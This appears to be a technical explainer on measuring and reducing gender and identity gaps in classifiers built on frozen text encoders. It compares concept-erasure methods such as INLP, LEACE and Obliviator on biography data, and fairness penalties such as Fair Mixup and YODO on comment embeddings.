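They recommend trying a linear classifier first, and their results give no reason to do otherwise for gender in biographies. One direction is enough to detect gender, but other directions may hold copies of the same information, which complicates methods that try to erase gender from the features.

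### Three sources of a gap and their controls

A gender gap in true positive rate (TPR) on frozen features can come from skewed labels, gendered content in the texts, or associations the encoder learned in pretraining. Each of these causes has a control that helps isolate it.

Skewed labels can produce a gap even if women and men write identical biographies apart from the pronouns. For example, a dataset might contain 100 surgeons and 100 nurses whose biographies would suit either job equally well. If 15 of the surgeons and 90 of the nurses are women, the most accurate rule is to call every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon. All the male surgeons are then classified correctly, but none of the female ones are. If each occupation had as many women as men, the pronoun would not help predict the occupation.

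The control balances the genders within each occupation in the training data. Orgad and colleagues did this with a frozen RoBERTa and a linear head, either by discarding biographies of the more common gender (subsampling) or by repeating biographies of the less common one (oversampling). They tested every head on data balanced in the same way. The last column below gives their summed gaps divided by 28, the number of occupations.

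| Training data for the head | Accuracy | Correlation of gap with women's share | Mean absolute TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | 0.84 | 0.110 |
| Oversampled | 81.5% | 0.44 | 0.055 |
| Subsampled | 83.1% | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| Gender words removed | 80.7% | 0.81 | 0.113 |

The encoder and its leakage are the same in all four rows. Changing only the head's training data nearly eliminated the correlation and halved the average gap. Removing the gender words from the training data had almost no effect, perhaps for the reason De-Arteaga and colleagues found with "she".

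Subsampling also shrinks the training set, which is a confound. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, found that measured bias on these biographies depends on training set size and on the metric. A stricter control would compare the balanced set with an unbalanced one of equal size. Oversampling discards no data and still halved the gap, so the smaller training set is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

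*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reports a conflicting result from fine-tuning all of RoBERTa's weights. Balancing the training data hardly changed the gaps, and the gaps for each occupation before and after balancing had a correlation of 0.94. Full fine-tuning cannot be the reason, because subsampling also lowered the correlation with the women's share in Orgad and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models, from 0.76 to 0.32. A likelier reason is that Steed and colleagues used scrubbed biographies. Balancing stops pronouns from helping to predict occupation, but scrubbing had already removed them. Neither study tested this explanation.

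A bag-of-words classifier trained on the same biographies serves as the control for gendered content. It has no pretraining, so any gap it shows must come from the texts and labels. If the labels are also balanced, the texts are the most likely source. De-Arteaga and colleagues' bag of words had a correlation of 0.85, and the frozen RoBERTa had 0.84. The test sets differed, but a true positive rate is calculated within one gender, so balancing the test set should not shift it systematically. The two results are similar only in pattern, since classifiers with the same correlation can have gaps of very different sizes.

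To isolate the effect of pretraining, Steed and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's pretrained weights with random ones and trained the model on the biographies. Its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained model, and the two models' gender gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.93. They also measured upstream bias, in this case how strongly the pretrained model associates each occupation with "she" or "he". In a regression over all their models, the share of women in the training data predicted the gaps far better than upstream bias did.

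This shows that the biographies alone can produce nearly the whole pattern. A frozen encoder could still contribute, because Steed and colleagues trained every weight, and full fine-tuning can overwrite associations that freezing would preserve. The matching control for the small-head design is a frozen encoder with random weights. Orgad and colleagues had one, but they measured only how easily a probe could extract gender from it, not the occupation gaps of a head trained on it. A smaller gap with random weights would suggest that pretraining adds to the gap only if the two classifiers were about equally accurate, because a classifier that never identifies an occupation correctly has a TPR gap of zero.

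## Removing gender information from frozen biography features

A developer who suspects that gender information in the feature vectors causes a gap can try to remove that information before the vectors reach the head. Researchers call this concept erasure. The encoder stays frozen, and the developer inserts a function $g$ between it and the head, so the classifier becomes $h(g(E(x)))$. The developer fits $g$ on stored vectors with known gender labels.

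On Bias in Bios, methods that hide gender only from linear probes have reduced the TPR gap by anything from almost nothing to about half. Methods that also hide it from nonlinear probes can reduce the gap further, but some of them lower the classifier's accuracy by more than 20 points.

### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works in rounds:

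1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the feature vectors $z$. Let $w$ be its weight vector.
2. Remove from every vector its component along $w$:
$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z}{w \cdot w}\, w .$$
Now $w \cdot z' = 0$ for every biography, so this classifier can no longer tell any two of them apart.
3. Train a new gender classifier on the vectors $z'$, remove its direction too, and continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

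Each direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so all the rounds combine into one projection matrix $P$, and $g(z) = Pz$.

An example with two features shows why one round of removal may not be enough. Suppose women's vectors average $(1, 1)$ and men's $(-1, -1)$, with independent normal noise that has variance 1 in the first feature and 4 in the second. The best linear classifier relies mostly on the first feature, which is less noisy. Its weights are proportional to $(4, 1)$, and it predicts gender correctly 87% of the time. Removing its direction leaves only the combination $z_1 - 4z_2$, which averages $-3$ for women and $3$ for men. A second classifier can still predict gender from it correctly 65% of the time. Removing the second direction as well leaves no information, because the vectors have only two dimensions.

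Ravfogel and colleagues took the last layer's classification-token vector from a frozen BERT, used INLP to remove up to 300 of its 768 dimensions, and trained a logistic-regression head on the result. For comparison, they also ran INLP on a bag of words and on summed fastText word vectors.

| Features | Rounds | Accuracy | TPR gap (root mean square) | Correlation of gap with women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
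| Bag of words | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| fastText | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| Frozen BERT | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

INLP halved the gap on frozen BERT and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. With word vectors, the correlation fell far below the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues had reached by deleting gender words, even though the biographies still contained all their pronouns. INLP also worked on the bag of words, which has no pretrained part, and accuracy rose there. The bag-of-words classifier's weights changed most for "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her".

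With a linear head, applying the projection is equivalent to restricting the head. If $W$ holds the head's weights, then $W(Pz) = (WP)z$, so the classifier is also a linear head on the original vectors, with weights $WP$. The encoder still outputs as much gender information as before. INLP only rules out heads that put weight on the removed directions.

### Equalising the group means

A linear gender classifier can work only with the difference between the groups' mean vectors, in a sense that the next part makes precise. INLP targets that difference indirectly, through the weights of successive classifiers. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023) removes it in one step. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters explain in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) that LEACE is the linear map that makes the group means equal while moving the vectors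 as little as possible in average squared distance.

For two groups, let $\delta = \mu_w - \mu_m$ be the difference between the women's and men's means. If the vectors have an overall mean of zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the LEACE formula becomes

$$z' = z - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\,\delta .$$

Substituting $\delta$ for $z$ gives zero, so the two means coincide afterwards. In the two-feature case above, the erased vector is $(z_1 - z_2)$ times $(0.2, -0.8)$. The combination $z_1 - z_2$ has mean zero in both groups, so LEACE can keep one dimension, whereas two rounds of INLP would delete both.

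SAL (spectral attribute removal) also equalises the means. With two groups, it removes each vector's component along $\delta$. In the same example, it returns $(z_1 - z_2)$ times $(0.5, -0.5)$, which holds the same information as the LEACE vector on a different scale. The average squared distance from the original vectors is 4.5 for SAL and 3.6 for LEACE.

### Linear guardedness and demographic parity

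Ravfogel and colleagues call a set of vectors linearly guarded for gender if no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than always guessing the more common gender. Holsteg and colleagues instead use zero covariance between the vectors and the gender label, which is easier to enforce. For two groups, this means that both have the same mean vector.

The two conditions are close but not identical. When the means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected log loss (the usual training loss) than one that ignores the vectors. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so each group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. Both groups have the same average score, so giving every vector that score would do at least as well. But a linear classifier can still be right more often than chance.

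Suppose that after erasure a linear head's score for some occupation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 among men, written $N(0,1)$, and $N(0,4)$ among women. The means match. If the head accepts everyone with a score above 1, it accepts

$$P(N(0,1) > 1) = 15.9\% \text{ of men} \quad\text{and}\quad P(N(0,4) > 1) = 30.9\% \text{ of women}.$$

The demographic parity gap is 15 points, even though the head is linear and the erasure worked as intended. With equal numbers of women and men, guessing "woman" for everyone above the threshold and "man" for everyone else would be right 57.5% of the time. The scores therefore meet the guardedness condition on means but not the one on accuracy.

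A two-layer head can exploit the difference in spread more fully. Its first layer can compute the positive and negative parts of the score, and its second can add them to get the absolute value. Guessing "woman" whenever the absolute value exceeds 1.36 is right 66% of the time. DistilBERT's ready-made classifier has a two-layer head, so linear erasure is less effective at preventing it from using gender. In Ravfogel and colleagues' test on GloVe word vectors, INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They state in their limitations section that INLP is not designed to ensure demographic parity and does not protect against nonlinear classifiers.

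### Erasing across all biographies or within one occupation

Men and women can have equal mean features over the whole dataset but different means among nurses or among surgeons, and the gap in true positive rate (TPR) depends on these within-occupation differences. When occupation and gender are correlated, equalising the overall means can create a TPR gap.

In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of women and men, 90% of the women are nurses and 10% are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. The first feature, $z_1$, is a noisy measure of occupation, with mean $1$ for nurses, mean $-1$ for surgeons and variance 1 within each occupation. The second, $z_2$, is $1$ for women and $-1$ for men. Women's vectors average $(0.8, 1)$ and men's $(-0.8, -1)$, so LEACE removes the direction $(0.8, 1)$, which contains information about occupation as well as gender, and leaves only the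 combination $z_1 - 0.8z_2$.

| Head | Accuracy | Female nurses recognised | Male nurses recognised | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate head on the original features | 93.0% | 98.2% | 46.1% | 87.6 points |
| Head using only the occupation feature | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 54.6 points |
| Most accurate head after LEACE | 61.8% | 57.9% | 96.4% | 5.0 points |

LEACE nearly achieves demographic parity here, but the gap in true positive rate changes sign. The combination of features that remains subtracts 0.8 from every woman's score and adds 0.8 to every man's. This offsets the fact that most of the women here are nurses, but it also gives a female nurse a lower nurse score than a male nurse with the same evidence.

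Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem in their biography experiment, where they trained the gender classifier in each round only on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation. Among nurses in the invented dataset, only the second feature predicts gender, so this version of INLP would remove that feature alone and produce the middle row, with no TPR gap and a large demographic parity gap. Choosing between the two kinds of erasure therefore also means choosing between fairness measures. The invented correlation is much stronger than the one in Bias in Bios, so these effects should be weaker with real erasure methods.

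### Frozen and fine-tuned features compared

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, tested erasure on the same biographies with frozen and with fully fine-tuned encoders. Their own method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), extends INLP to nonlinear gender classifiers. Each round trains a small neural network whose output $f(z)$ is positive for one gender and negative for the other. It then moves every vector to the point where the network is undecided:

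$$z' = z - \frac{f(z)}{\lVert \nabla f(z) \rVert^2}\,\nabla f(z) .$$

For a linear $f$, this is the INLP step. A network with ReLU units is linear within each of many small regions, so the step lands exactly on $f = 0$ if the vector stays in its region. The IGBP step moves the most strongly gendered biographies the furthest. An ordinary adversarial step would barely move them, because it follows the gradient of the log loss, which is almost zero for vectors that the network classifies with confidence. Every new text must pass through all the trained networks in turn, which slows the finished classifier.

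The table gives percentages, and the TPR gap is again a root mean square over the 28 occupations. Leakage is the accuracy of a gender probe with two hidden layers. R-LACE, another linear method, trains a projection against a linear gender classifier.

| Encoder weights | Erasure | BERT accuracy | BERT TPR gap | BERT leakage | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa TPR gap | RoBERTa leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
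| Frozen | None | 79.9 | 15.6 | 99.3 | 79.1 | 19.3 | 97.3 |
| Frozen | INLP | 75.7 | 13.5 | 95.8 | 76.8 | 10.7 | 81.3 |
| Frozen | R-LACE | 79.8 | 13.5 | 98.6 | 78.6 | 11.8 | 90.9 |
| Frozen | IGBP | 78.8 | 9.9 | 69.7 | 77.5 | 9.5 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 85.2 | 13.5 | 98.5 | 84.1 | 14.6 | 99.0 |
| Fine-tuned | INLP | 85.1 | 12.7 | 97.1 | 83.8 | 14.2 | 97.7 |
| Fine-tuned | R-LACE | 85.1 | 12.9 | 98.3 | 83.9 | 14.2 | 98.8 |
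| Fine-tuned | IGBP | 83.7 | 9.6 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 10.8 | 65.7 |

Without erasure, fine-tuning raised accuracy by about five points and reduced the gap by 2.1 points for BERT and 4.7 for RoBERTa, so freezing the encoder did not protect against the gap on this task. Leakage hardly changed, and for RoBERTa it rose while the gap fell. The gap may have shrunk because a classifier with better evidence about occupation gains less from using gender as a clue.

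The two linear methods narrowed the gap substantially on frozen RoBERTa, where INLP removed 44% of it. On the fine-tuned encoders they removed at most 6%, so most of that gap did not depend on the directions these methods delete. IGBP brought all four gaps to between 9.5 and 10.8 points and lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points. After IGBP, BERT's gap was nearly the same whether the encoder was frozen or fine-tuned.

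INLP's effect on frozen BERT is much smaller here than in Ravfogel and colleagues' own test, where it halved the gap. Its strength depends on how many rounds the developer runs and whether they train within occupations, and either choice could explain the difference. Readers can therefore learn little about INLP in general from a published result that omits these settings.

IGBP did not remove all the gender information either. About 54% of the biographies are men's, so a probe that predicts gender with 65% to 70% accuracy is still using some of that information. Iskander and colleagues tried wider and deeper networks in the erasure step, but these lowered the gap only slightly.

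### Why retraining the head can bring the gap back

After erasure, the developer can keep the head's old weights or retrain it. Holsteg and colleagues compared the two options on all 28 occupations, using LEACE, SAL and their own method, SPLICE (also known as SPLINCE). Like LEACE, SPLICE makes the group means equal, but it also leaves the covariance between the vectors and the occupation labels unchanged.

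| Erasure | Accuracy, old head | TPR gap, old head | Accuracy, retrained head | TPR gap, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31 | 14.20 | 81.55 | 14.24 |
| SAL | 78.35 | 13.26 | 81.47 | 12.90 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 12.12 | 81.62 | 13.13 |
| SPLICE | 81.11 | 12.36 | 81.64 | 13.27 |

Holsteg and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the biographies before they applied the erasure, so these features are not strictly frozen. The fine-tuning was light, with two passes of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The accuracy of about 81% is closer to that of Iskander and colleagues' frozen BERT than to that of their fine-tuned BERT.

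With the old head, LEACE reduced the gap by 2.1 points. Retraining the head reversed about half of that reduction. The old head had learned its weights on the original vectors, so erasure deleted the part of each score that came from the removed direction. The new head learns from the erased vectors, with labels that are still correlated with gender. It can fit those labels partly by using any remaining difference between women's and men's vectors, such as a difference in spread or in the means within an occupation, and the training loss does not penalize this.

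For SAL, however, retraining lowered the gap by 0.4 points and recovered three points of accuracy. All three methods ended up with similar results, which a theorem in the paper helps explain. They each remove the same direction $\delta$ and differ only in how they arrange what is left, so an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of another. A linear head on SAL vectors can therefore compute any score that a linear head on LEACE vectors can. If the training loss has a single best solution and no penalty on large weights, the retrained heads must make identical predictions. The vectors $(z_1 - z_2)(0.2, -0.8)$ and $(z_1 - z_2)(0.5, -0.5)$ from the earlier case are a small example of the same thing.

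A penalty on large weights breaks this equivalence, because a head needs larger weights to use a direction that the erasure has shrunk. Holsteg and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, distinguishing professors from everyone else, and made the training data progressively more skewed. In the most skewed version, 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance between the vectors and the professor label, SAL kept 0.1%, and SPLICE kept all of it by design. On test data without the skew, the retrained SPLICE classifier had higher overall and worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of gender and label where the classifier did worst). Its advantage disappeared when they made the penalty very small, as the theorem predicts.

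On the full task, none of these methods removed more than about a tenth of the gap once the head was retrained. Balancing the genders within each occupation roughly halved the average gap in Orgad and colleagues' experiment with a frozen RoBERTa. The two experiments used different encoders and averaged the gaps differently, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a developer who can change the head's training data should try balancing it before linear erasure.

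### Hiding gender from nonlinear probes

Stronger methods try to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for women and men. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) do this with a projection, as INLP does. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for the projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart the two groups' distributions are. With the kernel they use, this measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD worked better when they applied a version of LEACE first, because matching the distributions approximately did not always remove a strong difference in means.

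They compared it with two older methods, FaRM and KRaM, on frozen BERT vectors. Both train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each gender so that the genders no longer form recognisable clusters. The last column is the sum of the demographic parity gaps for all 28 occupations.

| Erasure on frozen BERT | Gender probe accuracy | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap | Summed demographic parity gap |
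|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.156 | 0.57 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 | 0.33 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 | 0.28 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.29 |

Guessing "man" every time would be right for 53.5% of these biographies, so all three methods bring gender prediction close to what guessing achieves. Each also lowers occupation accuracy by roughly 25 points. Keeping more dimensions reduces this loss. With 250 dimensions, LEOPARD's occupation accuracy was 70.1% and its TPR gap was 0.106. IGBP reached a similar gap on frozen BERT with 78.8% accuracy, while leaving more gender information in the vectors. For someone who cares only about the TPR gap, erasing nearly all gender information seems to sacrifice more accuracy than necessary.

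Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, work toward full erasure of gender information in small steps. Each round of their method, Obliviator, trains a small network to produce new vectors that depend less on gender, as measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and gender are independent. The training loss is also lower when the new vectors depend more on the original vectors and, in a supervised version, on the occupation labels. A second step then selects the combinations of the new vectors that are most informative about the quantities to be kept and have no covariance with gender. The output becomes the input to the next round.

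Obliviator reduced the TPR gap on frozen BERT from 0.157 to 0.046, the smallest gap among these studies. On frozen vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, it reduced the gap from 0.152 to 0.066.

Akbari and colleagues also found that a single type of probe can miss leakage. When they tried to erase gender in a single step with a deeper network, their neural probes fell to chance, but a support vector machine with a narrow kernel still predicted gender correctly about 80% of the time. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes could predict it too, so the information had still been present in a form that was hard to learn from. They therefore report the best result from ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines). A leakage figure from a single type of probe, including those in the two tables above, is only a lower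 limit on the gender information that remains.

The most recent of these methods loses much less accuracy. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then rebuild it. The first network turns $z$ into an erased vector. The second reconstructs $z$ from the erased vector and the person's gender label. Because the second network receives gender separately, the erased vector only needs to contain the other information in $z$. The loss is the reconstruction error plus an HSIC penalty on any dependence between the erased vector and gender. Training requires gender labels but no occupation labels, and the finished classifier needs neither.

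On frozen BERT features, the autoencoder kept occupation accuracy at about 74% when gender probes were about 56% accurate. At about the same leakage, Obliviator's occupation accuracy was 56% without occupation labels and 61% with them. One possible explanation is that rebuilding the whole vector preserves more information than keeping HSIC high, since HSIC depends on the choice of kernel and can be high even when much of the detail is gone.

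### What full independence guarantees and what it costs

If the erased vectors are fully independent of gender, so is everything that a head computes from them. For every head $h$ and every occupation $k$,

$$P(h(g(z)) = k \mid \text{woman}) = P(h(g(z)) = k \mid \text{man}) .$$

The demographic parity gap is zero for both linear and deep heads, including those trained later for a different task. Linear methods cannot guarantee a zero gap for all of these heads.

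Approximate erasure gives a weaker guarantee. Any head that makes a yes-or-no decision can also serve as a gender classifier, by guessing one gender for "yes" and the other for "no". In a sample with equal numbers of women and men, the better of the two assignments is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Delta_{DP}$, where $\Delta_{DP}$ is the demographic parity gap. If no classifier can predict gender with accuracy above $q$, then no head can have a gap above $2q - 1$. For example, if $q$ is 56%, the gap is at most 12 percentage points. However, $q$ must hold for every possible classifier, and researchers only test a few.

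The same reasoning in reverse shows that some of the results above fall short of independence. LEOPARD with 50 dimensions left a summed demographic parity gap of 0.29, so someone who saw only the predicted occupation could guess gender correctly about 57% of the time in a balanced sample. Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator on frozen BERT reduced the average gap per occupation from 0.0204 to 0.0147. Summed over the 28 occupations, that is a fall from 0.57 to 0.41, which would still allow correct guesses about 60% of the time. The vectors behind that result therefore still depended on gender, even though the TPR gap had fallen by 70%.

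Making the vectors fully independent of gender does not guarantee a TPR gap of zero. The gap is zero for every head only if the vectors are independent of gender within each occupation. If there are only two occupations, and women and men hold them in different proportions, the vectors can meet both conditions only if they contain no information about occupation. Within each occupation, women and men would have the same distribution of vectors, but the overall distribution for each gender would combine the two occupations' distributions in different proportions. These combinations can be equal only if the two occupations have the same distribution.

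Because of the correlation, requiring full independence is also enough by itself to limit accuracy. In the invented dataset of nurses and surgeons, an independent classifier must label the same share $r$ of women and men as nurses. When $r$ is between 0.1 and 0.9, it makes errors on at least $0.9 - r$ of the women and $r - 0.1$ of the men. These error rates average 40%, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Simai and colleagues prove that their method can remove gender and keep everything else, but the proof assumes that everything else is independent of gender. They point out that no method can do both perfectly when this assumption is false.

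In a controlled experiment by Akbari and colleagues, erasing an attribute lowered accuracy more when the attribute was more strongly correlated with the label. They erased dialect from the DeepMoji vectors of the Moji tweets and varied only the proportions of the two dialects among happy and sad tweets. When each sentiment class was split evenly between the dialects, erasing dialect until probes predicted it with 55% accuracy lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. With an 80–20 split, the same degree of erasure lowered it from 72.4% to 57.8%.

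In Bias in Bios, the correlation between gender and occupation probably does not by itself explain the largest accuracy losses. The summed demographic parity gap of the original frozen BERT classifier was 0.57. If women's and men's true occupations differ by about as much, then by the argument about nurses and surgeons, extended to 28 occupations, a classifier whose predictions are independent of gender can be at most about 86% accurate. Frozen BERT is 80% accurate with no erasure, which is already below that limit. Much of the drop to between 51% and 61% must then come from the erasure methods, or from the way the encoder mixes gender with occupation in its vectors.

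Results with other frozen encoders support the same conclusion. Simai and colleagues' autoencoder kept occupation accuracy at about 70% on GPT-2 vectors and 76% on DeepSeek vectors, while gender probes were 57% or 58% accurate. Both tests used the same biographies and labels. Akbari and colleagues found that supervised Obliviator lost only a little accuracy on DeepSeek vectors as it approached full erasure, and they conclude that the loss of accuracy depends partly on what a particular model has learned.

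## Comparing fairness methods on stored embeddings of online comments

Erasure methods change the feature vectors before the head receives them. Other methods change only how the head is trained, usually by adding a loss term that grows with the gap between groups. A researcher can therefore compute the vectors once and use the same file to train a head with each of these methods.

Several studies compare fairness methods on stored embeddings of Jigsaw's Civil Comments, where the group label records which identity a comment mentions. In *Fair Mixup*, Chuang and Mroueh (2021) introduced the setup that later studies followed. They turned each of the 22,835 comments that mention Black or Asian people into a 768-number BERT vector and trained a three-layer ReLU network on the vectors to predict toxicity. The vectors take up about 70 MB at four bytes per number. They repeated the training on ten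 random splits and averaged the results.

In this subset, 18.8% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 6.4% of those that mention Asian people. A perfect classifier would therefore have a demographic parity gap of 12.4 points, and any method with a smaller gap must misclassify some comments.

### A penalty on the path between two groups

Gap regularisation, the simplest penalty, adds $\lambda$ times the difference between the two groups' mean scores to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. However, the head can close this gap on the training comments and still show one on new comments.

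Fair Mixup also looks at points between the groups. Draw a random vector $z_a$ from one group and $z_b$ from the other, and blend them in proportion $t$. The head's average score on such blends is

$$\mu(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[f\big((1-t)\,z_a + t\,z_b\big)\big].$$

At $t=0$ this is the first group's mean score and at $t=1$ the second's, so the gap is $|\mu(1)-\mu(0)|$. Fair Mixup penalises all the movement along the way:

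$$R = \int_0^1 |\mu'(t)|\,dt, \qquad \mu'(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(z_t)\cdot(z_b - z_a)\big],$$

where $z_t$ is the blended vector. $R$ is never smaller than the gap. In practice, training draws one value of $t$ per batch instead of computing the integral. For equalized odds, the method uses one path for toxic comments and another for harmless ones, and adds the two penalties.

Suppose the feature vector is a single number $z$, group a's training comments all sit at $-1$ and group b's at $1$, and the head's score is $0.7 - 0.5|z|$. Both groups score 0.2, so the gap regularisation penalty is zero. But between the groups the score rises to 0.7 at $z = 0$ and falls back to 0.2, which gives $R = 1$. If group b's new comments sit at 0.6 instead of 1, they score 0.4, and a gap of 0.2 appears. If the score were constant between $-1$ and $1$, this shift would not create a gap.

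The method blends BERT vectors, and most of the blends correspond to no actual comment. The penalty is still mathematically valid, but it partly controls the head's behaviour on inputs it will never receive.

The extra term has an effect only if the head is nonlinear. If the score is $w \cdot z$, then $\mu'(t)$ is the same at every $t$ and $R$ equals the gap. For this linear case, with fixed features and a simplified loss, Chuang and Mroueh derive the best weights under gap regularisation. These are the direction that separates the labels, minus part of its projection onto the difference between the group means. As $\lambda$ grows, the subtracted part approaches the whole projection. SAL removes the direction of the difference between the group means from the vectors, so a strong gap penalty on a linear head comes close to linear erasure.

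### Fair Mixup's results on the comments

Chuang and Mroueh compared Fair Mixup with plain training, gap regularisation and adversarial debiasing, which trains the classifier against a second network that predicts the group from the classifier's output. They varied $\lambda$ and plotted average precision, which measures how well the scores rank toxic comments above harmless ones, against the gap. Fair Mixup had the best trade-off for both demographic parity and equalized odds. They report only curves, so the order of the methods is clear but the margins between them are not.

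They also plotted $\mu(t)$ for the trained heads. The curve was an inverted U for all the baselines, as in the one-number example, and nearly straight with a small slope for Fair Mixup. This fits their explanation, as does a check on census data, where gap regularisation did better on the training set and Fair Mixup did better on the test set. They did not report that check for the comments.

The gaps in these plots are differences in mean scores, and the equalized odds gap adds the difference for toxic comments to the difference for harmless ones. As with linear erasure, groups with equal mean scores can still receive different decisions, so on the census data Chuang and Mroueh also measured gaps in decisions, averaged over nine thresholds. Fair Mixup still did best on demographic parity but was roughly level with gap regularisation on equalized odds. Its lead on the comments might also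 shrink if gaps in decisions were measured there.

### How much the gaps vary between runs

The Fair Fairness Benchmark, by Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, compares methods of this kind under uniform conditions in 45,079 training runs. Most of the data are tables and face photographs, but for Jigsaw they followed Chuang and Mroueh's recipe of BERT vectors and a small network. These are the results of plain training, with the standard deviation over ten runs that differed in data split and random seed:

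| Measure on Jigsaw | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 0.7 points | 1% |
| Demographic parity gap, gender | 8.2 points | 3.4 points | 41% |
| Demographic parity gap, race | 4.6 points | 2.3 points | 50% |
| TPR gap, gender | 4.9 points | 3.9 points | 80% |

The gender gap varies from run to run even when the encoder is held constant. Its standard deviation is 3.4 points, so the difference between two methods' ten-run averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A method would have to lower the gap by about 3 points, more than a third of its size, to be distinguishable from chance. Running both methods on the same splits can reduce this noise because part of it cancels.

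Han and colleagues found the same contrast during training. On tables and images, the fairness curves varied much more between runs than the accuracy curves. For the comments, they describe the opposite trend in their discussion, but in the figure caption they again describe fairness as less stable. The results above support the caption. If the fairness gap is still fluctuating when training ends, the choice of stopping point can decide which method looks best. Han and colleagues stopped each run only after the learning rate had fallen below $10^{-5}$, which gave stable fairness results.

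Across the benchmark's datasets as a whole, penalising HSIC, used here to measure dependence between the predictions and the group, gave the best trade-off. Its advantage was clearest on tabular data and weaker on images. Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, and adjusting its strength setting did little to control them. The benchmark did not include Fair Mixup, so it does not test that method's lead on the comments.

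### Choosing a point on the trade-off

All these methods need a separate training run for each value of $\lambda$. *You Only Debias Once* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced YODO, which needs only one run. It keeps two sets of weights for the head, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. For each batch, it draws a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, uses the blended weights $(1-\alpha)\omega_1 + \alpha\omega_2$, and minimises the ordinary loss plus $\alpha$ times the gap. As a result, $\omega_1$ comes to favour accuracy and $\omega_2$ fairness. After training, the user picks $\alpha$ to set the balance between the two.

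On Jigsaw's BERT vectors, raising $\alpha$ steadily lowered the gap and raised the error rate. One trained YODO model traced the trade-off curve, while each baseline needed 20 models. With stored vectors, this saves only a modest amount of training time because small heads train quickly. On a census table, an ordinary run took 3.53 seconds and a YODO run took 4.25. The abstract gives 3.53 seconds as YODO's time, but the timing table lists it as the ordinary run's. The best overall penalty strength was 1 on the tables and at least 2 on the comments, so the tuning did not transfer between kinds of data.

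*Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents CPT, a method that lets the user specify a desired ratio between the fairness loss and the classification loss. CPT first steers training toward that ratio, then looks for updates that reduce both losses. To make those updates less noisy, it averages the gradients over many batches and ignores the gradients of small weights. The encoder was paraphrase-MiniLM-L3-v2, a small sentence encoder that produces 384-dimensional vectors, and the head had two dense layers with about 148,000 weights. Du and colleagues do not say whether the encoder was frozen, so this study may not belong with the others.

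The table compares CPT with a plain weighted sum of the two losses on Jigsaw. The gap is how far each racial group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates, in percentage points, added up over four groups.

| Ratio of fairness loss to classification loss | Weighted sum: accuracy | Weighted sum: gap | CPT: accuracy | CPT: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 74.8% | 7.4 | 73.2% | 7.9 |
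| 1 to 1 | 74.4% | 5.9 | 72.1% | 3.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 74.1% | 5.1 | 70.8% | 2.6 |
| 1 to 3 | 50.8% | 0.1 | 69.8% | 2.6 |

At moderate gaps, the weighted sum is the better choice. It reaches a gap of 5.1 with 74.1% accuracy, while CPT at a ratio of 3 to 2 has a gap of 5.3 with 72.5% accuracy. But when the user asks for more fairness, the weighted sum's accuracy falls until it is close to guessing in the last row. CPT covers the region between these extremes. A version of CPT without gradient averaging did better still at one setting, with a gap of 1.7 and 71.6% accuracy, so it is unclear how much gradient averaging contributes on new data.

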